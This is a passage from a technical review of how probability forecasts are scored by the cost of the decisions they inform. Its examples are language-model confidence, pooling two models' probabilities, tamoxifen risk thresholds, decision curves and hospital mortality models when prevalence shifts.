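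However, U-calibration doesn't measure usefulness. The uninformed forecaster has a U-calibration error of 0, so it scores better than the weld network on this measure, as it does on ECE, even though the network saves many users most of their costs. A normalised score is better for choosing between systems, and the regret at each threshold then shows which users should not use the chosen system's probabilities unadjusted.

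### Answers that come with a confidence

Language models usually give a single answer, sometimes with a confidence, instead of a probability for every possible answer. The user has to accept or reject the answer. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer and the confidence together by the cost of that decision. Accepting a wrong answer costs 1, accepting a right one costs nothing, and rejecting any answer costs γ, which might be the price of asking an expert. The user should reject the answer when u, the stated probability that it is wrong, exceeds γ. This is the cost-loss model with γ in place of C/L.

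Because γ differs between users, the measure averages the cost over all values of γ, with weights proportional to γ^(n−1). The evaluator chooses n. When there are very many possible answers, the penalties are:

| n | Penalty for a right answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | u | u − ln u |
| 1 | u² | 1 + (1 − u)² |

With n = 1, the measure is therefore the error rate plus the Brier score of the stated probability of error. With n = 0, it is the error rate plus the score with threshold weight 1/c, which suits users for whom a wrong answer is much worse than a rejection. The error rate is included because even a user who knew which answers were wrong would incur a loss by rejecting them. With a large n, the measure depends almost entirely on the error rate.

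Estienne and colleagues tested four language models on 455 trivia questions. They checked the answers by hand, because the automatic marking was often wrong and its mistakes changed the ranking of the systems. They obtained the confidence in three ways: from the probability the model gave to the exact words of its answer, by asking the model whether the answer was true and taking the probability of "True", and by asking it to state a number. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

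| Source of the confidence | Error rate | ECE | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.213 | 0.121 | 0.064 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.449 | 0.117 | 0.081 |
| Stated number | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.503 | 0.113 | 0.062 |

Asking for a number gave the lowest ECE but by far the highest cost for users with n = 0. This is probably because a few wrong answers came with very high confidence, which the n = 0 cost penalizes heavily. The differences at n = 1 are too small to rely on, since each method produced fewer than 30 wrong answers. All four models are well behind the current best, so the results are better evidence about the measures than about today's systems.

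The theory also implies that the confidence in an answer should be the total probability of all answers with the same meaning, because a user wants to know whether the answer is right, not whether the model would phrase it the same way again. Earlier researchers had found that this method works better, and Estienne and colleagues derive it from the cost of the decision.

Estienne and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on sorting news articles into four topics. Its normalised logarithmic score across all four probabilities was 0.81, which suggests that it was useful. With n = 0, however, its normalised cost was 1.00, so a user deciding whether to accept its answers would have gained nothing over the uninformed forecaster. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that normalised cost, like other measures that take probabilities at face value, isn't suitable for users who find their own threshold by trial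 and error.

### Combining two probabilities

A system may also have to combine two probabilities for the same question, perhaps from two models. The average of 0.3 and 0.8 is 0.55. Multiplying their odds gives 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, or a probability of 0.63. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that these two rules and two others always lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5, because each gives a result above 0.5 exactly when the two inputs add up to more than 1. Comparing error rates therefore can't distinguish them.

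The right rule for combining probabilities depends on where they come from. If a question has two equally likely readings and each probability is correct for one of them, averaging them is right. If two models start from a prior of 0.5 and use independent evidence, multiplying their odds is right. Tammet and colleagues simulated both situations and eight others, so they knew the correct probability in every case.

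The cost of using the wrong rule was measured for a hypothetical system that either releases an answer or sends it for human review. Review costs a fraction c of the loss from releasing a faulty answer. With independent evidence, multiplying the odds had the lowest cost at all five values of c tested, from 0.2 to 0.8. Averaging had the same cost at 0.5 but a higher cost at 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2, using the wrong rule raised the avoidable cost per answer from 0.165 to 0.182, or about 10 percent. When the question had two readings, averaging was best, and multiplying the odds had a higher cost at 0.2 and 0.8.

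They also drew Murphy diagrams covering every value of c and calculated the logarithmic score. With independent evidence, averaging scored 0.089 bits worse than the correct probability. With two readings, multiplying the odds scored worse than always stating 0.5.

Multiplying the two models' odds also counts the prior (the base rate) twice. If the prior is 0.3 and neither model finds any evidence, both state 0.3, but the product of their odds gives a probability of 0.16. Dividing the product by the prior odds once restores the correct 0.3. In the simulation with a prior of 0.3, omitting this correction worsened the logarithmic score by 0.056 bits per case.

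In real systems, nobody knows in advance how much two models rely on the same evidence. In a simulation where each report combined a shared observation with a private one, no single multiplier for the log-odds gave the correct probability in every case, because the right adjustment varied from case to case. The best multiplier scored 0.044 bits worse than the correct probability.

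## Breast cancer prevention: scoring only the plausible thresholds

A guarantee for every possible user is valuable when a forecaster knows nothing about the users' costs. Doctors who prescribe preventive drugs usually know more. They may disagree about the right threshold for treatment but agree that it lies within a narrow range.

One such drug is tamoxifen, which lowers the risk of breast cancer in healthy women but can have harmful side effects. A common threshold for offering it is a 1.66 percent risk of breast cancer within five years. Women under 60 generally needed at least that risk to enter a major trial of the drug. Tamoxifen cut the number of breast cancers in that trial by 49 percent, according to *Development of a Bayesian Classifier for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification*. *Risk determination and prevention of breast cancer* reports that the US Preventive Services Task Force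 used the same cutoff in its 2013 guidance but suggested that 3 percent might be more appropriate, given the drug's toxicity. Flores and colleagues note that 2 percent is also common in the literature. In its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2019), which it is now updating, the task force recommends offering such drugs to women with an increased risk of breast cancer and a low risk of adverse effects.

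These thresholds imply that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is 59, 49 or 32 times as bad as treating a woman who won't. If tamoxifen prevents half of all cases, treating 1,000 women prevents about 8 cancers when their risk is 1.66 percent and about 15 when it is 3 percent. Doctors who wait for a 3 percent risk therefore believe that preventing 15 cancers justifies the side effects in 1,000 women, but preventing 8 doesn't.

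### Net benefit

Medical researchers often compare risk models by decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For each threshold c, the evaluator assumes that doctors treat every patient whose stated risk is at least c, and calculates

net benefit = TP − FP × c/(1 − c).

TP is the fraction of all patients who are treated and have the disease, and FP is the fraction who are treated and don't have it. The factor c/(1 − c) is the harm of a needless treatment relative to the benefit of a necessary one. At a threshold of 10 percent it is 1/9, so the harm of nine needless treatments equals the benefit of one necessary treatment.

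In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare net benefit to a wine importer's net profit, with c/(1 − c) as the exchange rate between the currency of the costs and that of the income. In their medical example, 10 percent of men with a raised blood marker have high-grade prostate cancer. A second test detects 40 percent of these cancers and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of the other men. At a threshold c of 10 percent, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Biopsying everyone or no one has a net benefit of 0 at this threshold. At a threshold of 5 percent, the test has a net benefit of 0.035 and biopsying everyone has one of 0.053, so a doctor with that threshold should biopsy everyone without using the test.

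Net benefit is closely related to the expected cost used in earlier sections. Suppose again that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The model misses a fraction π − TP of all patients, where π is the base rate, so the average cost is c × FP + (1 − c) × (π − TP). Taking out the factor 1 − c gives

average cost = (1 − c) × (π − net benefit).

*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) gives the same equation. At any single threshold, the model with the highest net benefit therefore also has the lowest expected cost. For thresholds at or above the base rate π, net benefit divided by π is the relative economic value that meteorologists use.

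A decision curve, which plots net benefit against the threshold, therefore contains the same information as a Murphy diagram, but its users usually restrict it to thresholds that someone might reasonably choose. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, do this for a model tested on 740 men who had prostate biopsies. They reason that a very cautious man might want a biopsy at a 10 percent risk of cancer, but that few men would wait for a 50 percent risk, because that would mean treating a needless biopsy as being as bad as a missed cancer. They choose a range of 10 to 40 percent, and using the model was better than biopsying everyone or no one throughout that range.

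### The case against the Brier score

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that averaging over all thresholds can lead to choosing the wrong test. In its main example, surgeons must decide whether to remove lymph nodes to which a cancer may have spread. Removing them is fairly harmless, but missing the spread lets the cancer return. The base rate is 20 percent. The paper compares a sensitive test, which detects 95 percent of cases but gives false alarms for half of the other patients, with a specific test, which detects 50 percent of cases and gives false alarms for 5 percent of the others.

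| Test, policy or model | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |

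The Brier score ranks the specific test, treating no one, and the model that underestimates risk above their alternatives. A surgeon with a threshold of 5 percent should prefer the alternative in each case.

The integral over thresholds explains the disagreement about the tests. At a threshold of c, the average cost is 0.01 + 0.39c with the sensitive test and 0.10 − 0.06c with the specific one. The two costs are equal at c = 0.2, and the specific test is better above that. The Brier score puts 80 percent of its weight on thresholds above 0.2, but no surgeon in this example would have a threshold that high.

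Those Brier scores treat a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0. Using the actual frequency of disease after each result instead brings the scores much closer, to 0.139 for the sensitive test and 0.117 for the specific one, but the order is the same. Assel and colleagues also found the same pattern in a published study of Zika infection. A rule with a sensitivity of 81 percent and a specificity of 58 percent had a much worse Brier score than one with a sensitivity of 29 percent and a specificity of 97 percent.

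They object to the Brier score only for choosing tests and models for use in the clinic. They have used it in the early stages of building models, and they did not examine versions that weight the two errors differently. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) recommends reporting the score together with other measures, such as net benefit.

### Clipping the forecasts

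Flores and colleagues agree that the Brier score includes thresholds nobody would use, but think the solution is to average over a narrower range. The evaluator chooses the lowest plausible threshold, a, and the highest, b. Any stated probability below a becomes a, and any above b becomes b. This "clipping" changes no decision at a threshold between a and b.

Let r be the clipped probability and suppose that thresholds are spread evenly between a and b. The costs add up as they did for the full range, but the integrals now stop at a and b. If the event happens, the total is

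∫(r→b) (1 − c) dc = [(1 − r)² − (1 − b)²] / 2.

If the event does not happen, it is

∫(a→r) c dc = (r² − a²) / 2.

Dividing by b − a gives the average cost per user. In each case, the numerator is the Brier penalty for the clipped forecast minus the penalty for the best forecast that clipping allows (b if the event happens, a if it doesn't). With a = 0 and b = 1, the result is half the ordinary Brier score. Flores and colleagues again omit the factor of one half from their theorem, although their proof ends with twice the average cost.

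For the logarithmic version, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). The totals are

∫(r→b) dc/c = ln(b/r) if the event happens, and

∫(a→r) dc/(1 − c) = ln((1 − a)/(1 − r)) if it does not.

We convert these totals to averages by dividing by the width of the range in log-odds, ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a)). Both totals are positive or zero, as costs should be. The published formula has the opposite sign, so anyone who used it as printed and chose the model with the lowest score would get the worst one.

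For tamoxifen, with a = 1.66 percent and b = 3 percent, the average costs for one woman are:

| Stated risk | Cancer, Brier version | Cancer, logarithmic version | No cancer, Brier version | No cancer, logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66% or less | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.728 | 0.670 | 0.0046 | 0.0057 |
| 3% or more | 0 | 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0227 |

The Brier version penalizes a model as much for wrongly giving one woman a low risk as for wrongly giving 42 women a high risk. For a woman who develops cancer, the ordinary Brier score gives a penalty of 0.98 for a stated risk of 1 percent and 0.94 for a stated risk of 3 percent, so the difference that matters most for her treatment hardly affects the score.

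Clipping also resolves most of Assel and colleagues' examples. Averaged over thresholds from 5 to 20 percent, the cost is 0.059 with the sensitive test, 0.093 with the specific test, 0.100 if surgeons treat everyone and 0.175 if they treat no one, so the sensitive test now ranks first. Treating everyone has a much higher net benefit than the specific test at 5 percent, but it does badly near 20 percent, so its average cost is still slightly higher.

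Flores and colleagues simulated the examples again and report the same order for these four. Their results for the continuous models are less reliable. They give the "well calibrated" model a Brier score of 0.17, but no calibrated model can score worse than the uninformed forecaster, whose score at this base rate is 0.16.

### Four models of breast cancer risk

Flores and colleagues then compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network. Two were logistic regressions from earlier work, one of which used breast density as a predictor. The other two used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained one in the usual way and modified the other to use an internal decision threshold of 2 percent.

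| Measure | Regression without density | Regression with density | Ordinary XGBoost | XGBoost with 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Clipped Brier score, 1.66–3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Clipped logarithmic score, 1.66–3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

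The modified model has by far the worst Brier and logarithmic scores but the best clipped versions of both. Its advantage isn't visible in the ordinary scores because so little of them comes from the relevant thresholds, 1.66 to 3 percent. For the other three models, that range contributes only about 2.5 percent of the Brier score and 10 percent of the logarithmic score.

The clipped scores in the table are totals over the range. Dividing the modified model's logarithmic total by the range's width in log-odds, 0.6055, gives an average cost of 0.0203, on a scale where failing to prevent a cancer costs about 1. Dividing its Brier total by twice the width in probability, 2 × 0.0134, also gives 0.0203. Without the factor of two, the Brier average would be 0.041, so the experiment supports the corrected formula.

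The other three models each have an average cost of about 0.025, which is worse than offering tamoxifen to every woman without using a model. The only cost of that policy is needless treatment, which averages at most 0.0233 per woman over these thresholds. The modified model does better than treating everyone if fewer than 10 percent of the women developed cancer, and better than treating no one if more than about 2.1 percent did. Comparing the four models only with one another would not show whether the best of them is worth using.

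Flores and colleagues plotted the cost at each threshold, and the modified model's curve was the lowest in and around the range from 1.66 to 3 percent. The model therefore still ranks first if the bounds change moderately. If the range widens towards 0 to 100 percent, the model eventually ranks last because its costs are high at higher thresholds. In this case, a doctor could also have chosen the model from the plot, without averaging.

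The result is only one comparison on one dataset, and it isn't surprising that a model built around a 2 percent threshold does well near 2 percent. The guidelines' thresholds are for five-year risk, but Flores and colleagues quote them without stating that period and don't say how many years their models' predictions cover. If the models predict risk over a shorter period, the matching thresholds would be lower, and the models could rank differently there.

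### What clipping hides

A clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives no weight to thresholds outside the range. If a woman's risk is 4 percent, the score is the same whether the model predicts 4 percent or 40 percent, because both lead to the same decision at any threshold up to 3 percent. But a woman who hears that her risk is 40 percent may be frightened, or may consider surgery, for which the sensible threshold is much higher. The modified model's poor Brier score suggests that its probabilities may not be suitable for other purposes.

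Net benefit at a single threshold has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Zhu and colleagues simulated a calibrated model, then distorted it by moving every prediction one unit of log-odds further from a 30 percent threshold, raising the risks above the threshold and lowering those below it. Both versions had a net benefit of 0.384 at that threshold because the distortion changed no decisions there.

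Their solution is a smooth weight function that concentrates on the plausible thresholds. It is never zero between 0 and 1, so the score is strictly proper. With weights from a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which peaks at 0.2, the calibrated model scored 0.073 and the distorted one 0.076. Under the same weights, two calibrated models with the same AUC (0.831) and the same Brier score received different scores, 0.073 for the one that was more useful at low thresholds and 0.096 for the other.

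Hand's H-measure uses the same kind of weights but assumes that users correct the probabilities first. Zhu and colleagues take the probabilities as stated, so their score also penalizes poor calibration.

Flores and colleagues object that doctors can't easily say how spread out such a distribution should be. For example, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15) both peak at 1/8, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, but the second is narrower. Zhu and colleagues answer that the exact shape seldom matters, and in their prostate cancer example the models ranked in the same order under both distributions. They also suggest estimating the distribution by showing doctors a series of patients with their risks and asking which they would treat.

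Both approaches are reasonable. An evaluator can use the clipped score to choose a model for one decision and a strictly proper score to check its probabilities more widely.

### Choosing the bounds

The choice of bounds is also a judgement. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues stop the prostate biopsy curve at 20 percent because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk of high-grade cancer before accepting a biopsy. The 2008 range for any prostate cancer went up to 40 percent. The data used to test the model can't show whether either limit is too strict.

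When two options are nearly equal, slightly moving the bounds can change which one has the lower average cost. In the lymph node example, the specific test has a lower average cost than treating everyone over thresholds from 5 to 20 percent. If the upper bound is 18 percent, treating everyone has the lower cost, 0.0920 against 0.0931. An evaluator who reports only one range should also show the curve, so readers can see how close the options are.

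Averaging net benefit instead of cost can also change such close results. Over thresholds from 5 to 18 percent, the specific test is again ahead, with an average net benefit of 0.0947 against 0.0944 for treating everyone. By the formula that links the two measures, averaging net benefit evenly weights the cost at each threshold c by 1/(1 − c), so higher thresholds count more.

The two averages make different assumptions about patients. Net benefit gives every correctly treated patient a value of 1, whatever the threshold. The cost measure fixes the loss from untreated disease and lets the burden of treatment vary. Flores and colleagues prefer the second because men who agree on the value of surviving prostate cancer may disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. A man who minds them more has a higher threshold and also gains less from treatment when he does have cancer. (The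 formula they print for average net benefit contains another slip. Its penalty for a patient with the disease rises with the stated risk r, when it should be 1 − r.)

For tamoxifen the choice hardly matters, since 1/(1 − c) rises only from 1.02 to 1.03 across the range of plausible thresholds. For prostate biopsies, where the thresholds range from 10 to 40 percent, it rises from 1.11 to 1.67, so the evaluator should decide which assumption fits the patients.

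Any average also combines patients whom a doctor could consider separately. *Risk determination and prevention of breast cancer* reports that the balance of benefit and harm depends on a woman's age, her race or ethnicity, the drug and whether she has a uterus. If that is why the thresholds differ, the model with the best average score from 1.66 to 3 percent could be the wrong one for older women. Evaluators who know which thresholds apply to which women should score the groups separately. The average is more suitable when doctors disagree about the threshold for the same patient.

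### Which metrics do researchers use?

Such scores are rare in machine learning. Flores and colleagues reviewed 2,610 papers from the conferences ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). The table gives the main figures from their review.

| Conference | Papers reporting accuracy | Papers reporting AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 55.8% | Less than accuracy |
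| FAccT | 61.3% | Less than accuracy |
| CHIL | 33.6% | 78.8% |

Accuracy is equivalent to net benefit at a threshold of 50 percent, so in the tamoxifen example it would weight a missed cancer and a needless prescription equally, and a model that never recommended the drug would score very well. AUC suits decisions about a fixed number of places, but doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to as many women as would benefit. Flores and colleagues therefore recommend net benefit when decisions are independent and the threshold is known, and a clipped score when only its range is known. They also worked out a version of AUC for a limited range of thresholds but advise against it, because the model's outputs would still determine how much each threshold in the range counts.

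Claude 3.5 Haiku recorded the metrics. A stronger language model then checked the papers on yes-or-no classifiers, and Flores and colleagues checked a few by hand. These checks largely confirmed the counts for accuracy and AUC, but it was sometimes unclear whether a paper used precision and recall as separate metrics. The stronger model also classified most of the decisions in these papers as independent of one another, but Flores and colleagues left this out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning.

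The survey is good evidence of what researchers report, but weaker evidence that they chose badly. Many papers at a general conference introduce a training method and test it on standard datasets without a patient or doctor in mind, so they have no plausible range of thresholds to use. The criticism applies more clearly to the papers on health, because health researchers could often ask a clinician what risk would justify treatment.

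## Hospital mortality: when the base rate changes between places

The comparison of tamoxifen models varied the threshold for treatment but used one base rate, that of the women in the data. In hospitals, the threshold is often fixed while the base rate varies. For example, a hospital group may have agreed how many needless transfers to intensive care are worth one prevented death, while the share of patients who die differs widely between its hospitals. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists case selection and season among the reasons prevalence differs between a model's development data and the place where doctors use it. Developers also often add to the difference deliberately by training medical models on data with a larger share of events than doctors will see.

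### Correcting a model for a new base rate

Elkan's correction for label shift replaces the old prior odds with the new ones:

corrected odds = stated odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)],

where π₀ is the old prevalence and π₁ the new one. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, notes that the correction is popular in credit risk, and that a version for logistic regression was known by 1979.

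Suppose a model comes from hospitals where 10 percent of patients died, and a hospital with a mortality of 5 percent adopts it. The prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/19, so the hospital multiplies all stated odds by 9/19, or 0.474. A stated risk of 10 percent becomes 5 percent, 30 percent becomes 17 percent and 60 percent becomes 42 percent. The correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, and it doesn't remove any existing error. If the model's odds were double what they should have been before the correction, they are still double afterward.

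The hospital can estimate how well the corrected model will work by reweighting the old test cases. Each death counts π₁/π₀ = 0.5 times and each survivor (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀) = 1.056 times, so 100 deaths and 900 survivors count as 50 and 950. Suppose the hospital acts on corrected risks of at least 25 percent, which selects 40 of the deaths and 45 of the survivors. After reweighting, these count as 20 and 47.5, so about 30 percent of the selected patients would die in the new hospital, compared with 47 percent in the test data.

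Larger changes in prevalence have much larger effects. Baygin and colleagues consider a test that detects 80 percent of events and gives false alarms for 10 percent of non-events. As the prevalence falls from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 88.9 percent to 0.8 percent.

### Averaging over a range of prevalences

Reweighting is enough if the evaluator knows the new prevalence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, the second 2025 paper by Flores and colleagues, covers the case where the evaluator knows only a range. The evaluator fixes the cost ratio, chooses a lowest prevalence a and a highest prevalence b, perhaps after asking clinicians, and averages the cost of decisions over the prevalences in between.

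The average gives equal weight to equal intervals of log-odds because a condition's prevalence can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more. Over the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this puts about half of the weight on prevalences below 1 in 1,000. Averaging evenly over prevalence itself would put only 9 percent there.

Since costs and priors are interchangeable in a decision, an evaluator could instead combine them into one effective prior, as in speaker recognition. Flores and colleagues keep them separate so that clinicians can judge each in familiar terms. They don't average over both at once because the resulting formulas contain the dilogarithm, a special function that few practitioners use.

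With equal costs, the calculation is the one behind Cllr, with limits. If a patient's evidence has a likelihood ratio of L, the user starts to act once the prevalence reaches 1/(1 + L). Let r be this value after clipping it to the range from a to b. If the patient dies, the user was wrong at every prevalence from a to r. If the patient survives, the user was wrong from r to b. The totals are

ln((1 − a)/(1 − r)) for a patient who dies, and

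ln(b/r) for a patient who survives.

The evaluator adds the average of the first over all deaths to the average of the second over all survivors, then divides by the width of the range in log-odds. The result is the average error rate. (For unequal costs, Flores and colleagues give a formula on the scale of net benefit. Its printed constant is twice too large: with equal costs, it gives a perfect classifier an average accuracy of 2.)

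The detector that is right 90 percent of the time gives these average error rates with equal costs:

| Range of prevalence | Ignoring the detector | Honest version | Overconfident version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 10% |
| 1% to 50% | 14.9% | 6.9% | 10% |

As in the speaker recognition example, users of the calibrated version never act at prevalences below 10 percent, while users of the overconfident version act on every positive report. If the range of prevalences extends to 50 percent, even the overconfident version is better on average than no detector, but it still does as much harm in low-prevalence hospitals.

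The fixed cost ratio matters just as much. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, users of both versions act on positive reports at almost every base rate between 1 and 10 percent. If a miss costs 1, their average cost is 0.014, compared with 0.040 for never acting. Both versions, which were useless and harmful with equal costs, now remove about two thirds of the cost.

Holding the costs fixed while the prevalence π changes may be wrong. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that in areas such as financial supervision the cost of a miss grows roughly in proportion to 1/π as events become rarer. The evidence needed for action would then hardly depend on the prevalence. Such a rise in cost is plausible for a bank failure that nobody was prepared for, but less plausible for a hospital, where a preventable death is just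 as bad whether few or many other patients die.

The average also assumes that every user knows the local prevalence and corrects for it. It describes a group of hospitals that each know their own mortality rate, but is too optimistic for a single hospital that has to guess its rate.

### AUC as an average over prevalences

Hand read AUC as an average over costs that the classifier itself determines. Flores and colleagues give a similar reading in terms of prevalence. Take a classifier that is calibrated on data with equal numbers of events and non-events, and draw one of its outputs, t, at random from those data. Then measure its accuracy at a prevalence of 1 − t, with equal costs and corrected probabilities. The average accuracy over all such draws is the AUC. (The paper's theorem puts a factor of one half in front of the average, which is a slip.)

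The honest 90 percent detector states 0.9 and 0.1 equally often in balanced data, so the average covers prevalences of 10 and 90 percent. Its accuracy is 90 percent at both, and its AUC is 0.90. The strict and broad tests from the dispute over AUC also score 0.90, but over other prevalences:

| Test | Prevalences in the average, with their weights | Accuracy at each |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (finds 80% of events, no false alarms) | 0% (weight 0.4) and 83% (weight 0.6) | 100% and 83% |
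| Broad (finds every event, 20% false alarms) | 17% (weight 0.6) and 100% (weight 0.4) | 83% and 100% |

Part of each test's score comes from places where nobody has the condition or everybody does, so no one needs a test. A hospital with 5 percent prevalence gets no weight in either average. An evaluator who sets the range instead scores both tests over the same prevalences.

### Mortality scores for two groups of patients

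Flores and colleagues applied their method to APACHE IV scores, which estimate an intensive care patient's risk of dying in hospital. They used the small, freely available part of eICU, a database of US intensive care stays, and compared African American with Caucasian patients. Both accuracy and AUC were higher for the African American patients, which suggests that the scores work better for them.

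A model can be more accurate in one group than in another just because fewer of the group's members die. Suppose a model misses 30 percent of deaths and gives false alarms for 4 percent of survivors in a group with a mortality of 10 percent. Its accuracy is 93.4 percent. In a second group, with a mortality of 5 percent, it does slightly worse on both measures, missing 32 percent of deaths and giving false alarms for 4.5 percent of survivors, but its accuracy is 94.125 percent. If the second group's mortality were also 10 percent, the accuracy would be 92.75 percent. The second group's lead of 0.725 points is therefore a gain of 1.375 points from lower mortality minus a loss of 0.65 points from the model's poorer performance.

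The eICU comparison followed this pattern. The model's overall accuracy was higher for African American patients, but at equal mortality it was lower for them throughout the range between the two groups' death rates. The difference in mortality therefore more than explained their higher overall accuracy, and the model's worse performance for them made the gap smaller.

To explain the poorer performance, Flores and colleagues recalibrated the scores separately for each group and measured the calibration loss. The recalibrated scores discriminated better among African American patients, in line with the higher AUC. But the original scores were badly calibrated for these patients, and the calibration loss outweighed the better discrimination. Caucasian patients' scores had almost no calibration loss. Discrimination and calibration loss are both in units of accuracy, so a reader can compare them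 directly.

These findings don't support a conclusion about APACHE IV. About 10 percent of the patients died and about 10 percent were African American, so 1,000 patients include only about 10 African American deaths. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap in performance includes zero. In the full database, Flores and colleagues found that the scores were of similar quality for both groups and that most of the difference in usefulness came from mortality. The calibration loss was still larger for African American patients, but the effect was far smaller.

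Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, studied the closely related APACHE IVa scores of 122,919 eICU patients. The AUC was 0.87 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. Overall, the scores predicted 14,097 deaths, but 10,562 occurred. Actual deaths were 67 percent of the predicted number for Black patients and 76 percent for White patients, a statistically significant difference.

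So there is good evidence of a calibration gap in the direction that the small sample suggested. The gap probably looks minor in the full-data analysis by Flores and colleagues because accuracy depends only on decisions at a risk threshold of 50 percent, and predicting 6 percent for a patient whose risk is 4 percent never changes such a decision. The gap could still matter to a hospital that rations beds at a lower threshold, or to a regulator who judges intensive care units by comparing actual with predicted deaths. Sarkar and colleagues warn that such a comparison would make a unit with many Black patients look better than it is.

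### When the causes come first

All these corrections assume that patients who have the event look the same from place to place, and that patients who don't have it do too. This is reasonable for diagnosis. Pneumonia, for example, causes fever in much the same way whether 5 or 20 percent of a clinic's patients have it.

In forecasting, the causes come before the event. One hospital may have more deaths than another because it admits older and sicker patients, even though two patients with the same age and illness have the same risk in either hospital. The distribution of the evidence then differs between the hospitals while the probability of the event given the evidence stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, as in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025). A calibrated forecast needs no correction in this case, and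 correcting it can do harm.

Suppose a model gives severe cases a 45 percent risk of death and mild cases a 5 percent risk, and these risks are correct everywhere. In the hospital that developed the model, half the patients are severe cases and mortality is 25 percent. In a second hospital, one in eight patients is a severe case and mortality is 10 percent. Someone who assumes label shift will divide all the odds of death by three.

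| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Average in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk, as the model states it | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| Risk after the correction | 21.4% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 25 percent. With the original forecasts, the second hospital acts on its severe cases. Per 1,000 patients, it has about 69 false alarms and 44 misses, for a cost of about 200. With the corrected forecasts, it never acts and misses all 100 deaths. This costs 300, the same as having no model, so the correction removes all of the forecast's value.

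The last column of the table shows the mistake, because corrected probabilities should average to the new base rate. Tasche gives a similar example with 17 credit ratings, where the default rate rises from 1 to 5 percent and the distribution of borrowers also changes. The label-shift correction produces an average of 6 percent. Several other corrections produce the right average of 5 percent but assign different probabilities to the same borrower, so the new base rate alone does not determine the right correction. His own methods also require discrimination, as measured by AUC, to stay the same.

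That requirement is an assumption about what has changed. In the hospital example, the model classes 90 percent of the patients who die as severe in the first hospital but only 56 percent in the second. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves the general rule for cases where only the mix of causes changes. A model that predicts an effect from its causes stays calibrated, but its discrimination usually changes. A model that infers a cause from its effects keeps the same discrimination, but its calibration changes.

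Van Amsterdam tested half of this rule on 1,170 studies, each of which had checked a published model of cardiovascular disease on new patients. The change in AUC varied about eight times as much for forecasts of future events as for diagnoses. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the studies were of diagnostic models, and the data included no usable measure of calibration. He also concedes that many diagnostic models use causes such as age, and that the detection rates of real tests do vary with prevalence.

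Flores and colleagues call label shift "incoherent" for weather forecasts, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's weather and not the reverse. They also write that when the features cause the outcome, the problem often calls for other methods, such as survival analysis. The eICU analysis seems to have the same problem, because it predicts death in hospital from a patient's first day in intensive care, and the patient's condition that day helps cause the death. If one group has lower mortality because fewer of its members arrive severely ill, those who die will look less ill on average, and the model will miss more of them. A comparison that reweights the deaths would then make a difference between the patients look like a fault in the model.

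The opposite assumption may not hold for forecasts either. The kidney injury models for US veterans also predicted a future event, yet they lost their calibration while keeping their discrimination. Better treatment can lower the risk of patients who look the same on admission, which is neither label shift nor covariate shift. An evaluator should therefore check calibration and discrimination in the new place before choosing a correction.

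### Estimating the new prevalence

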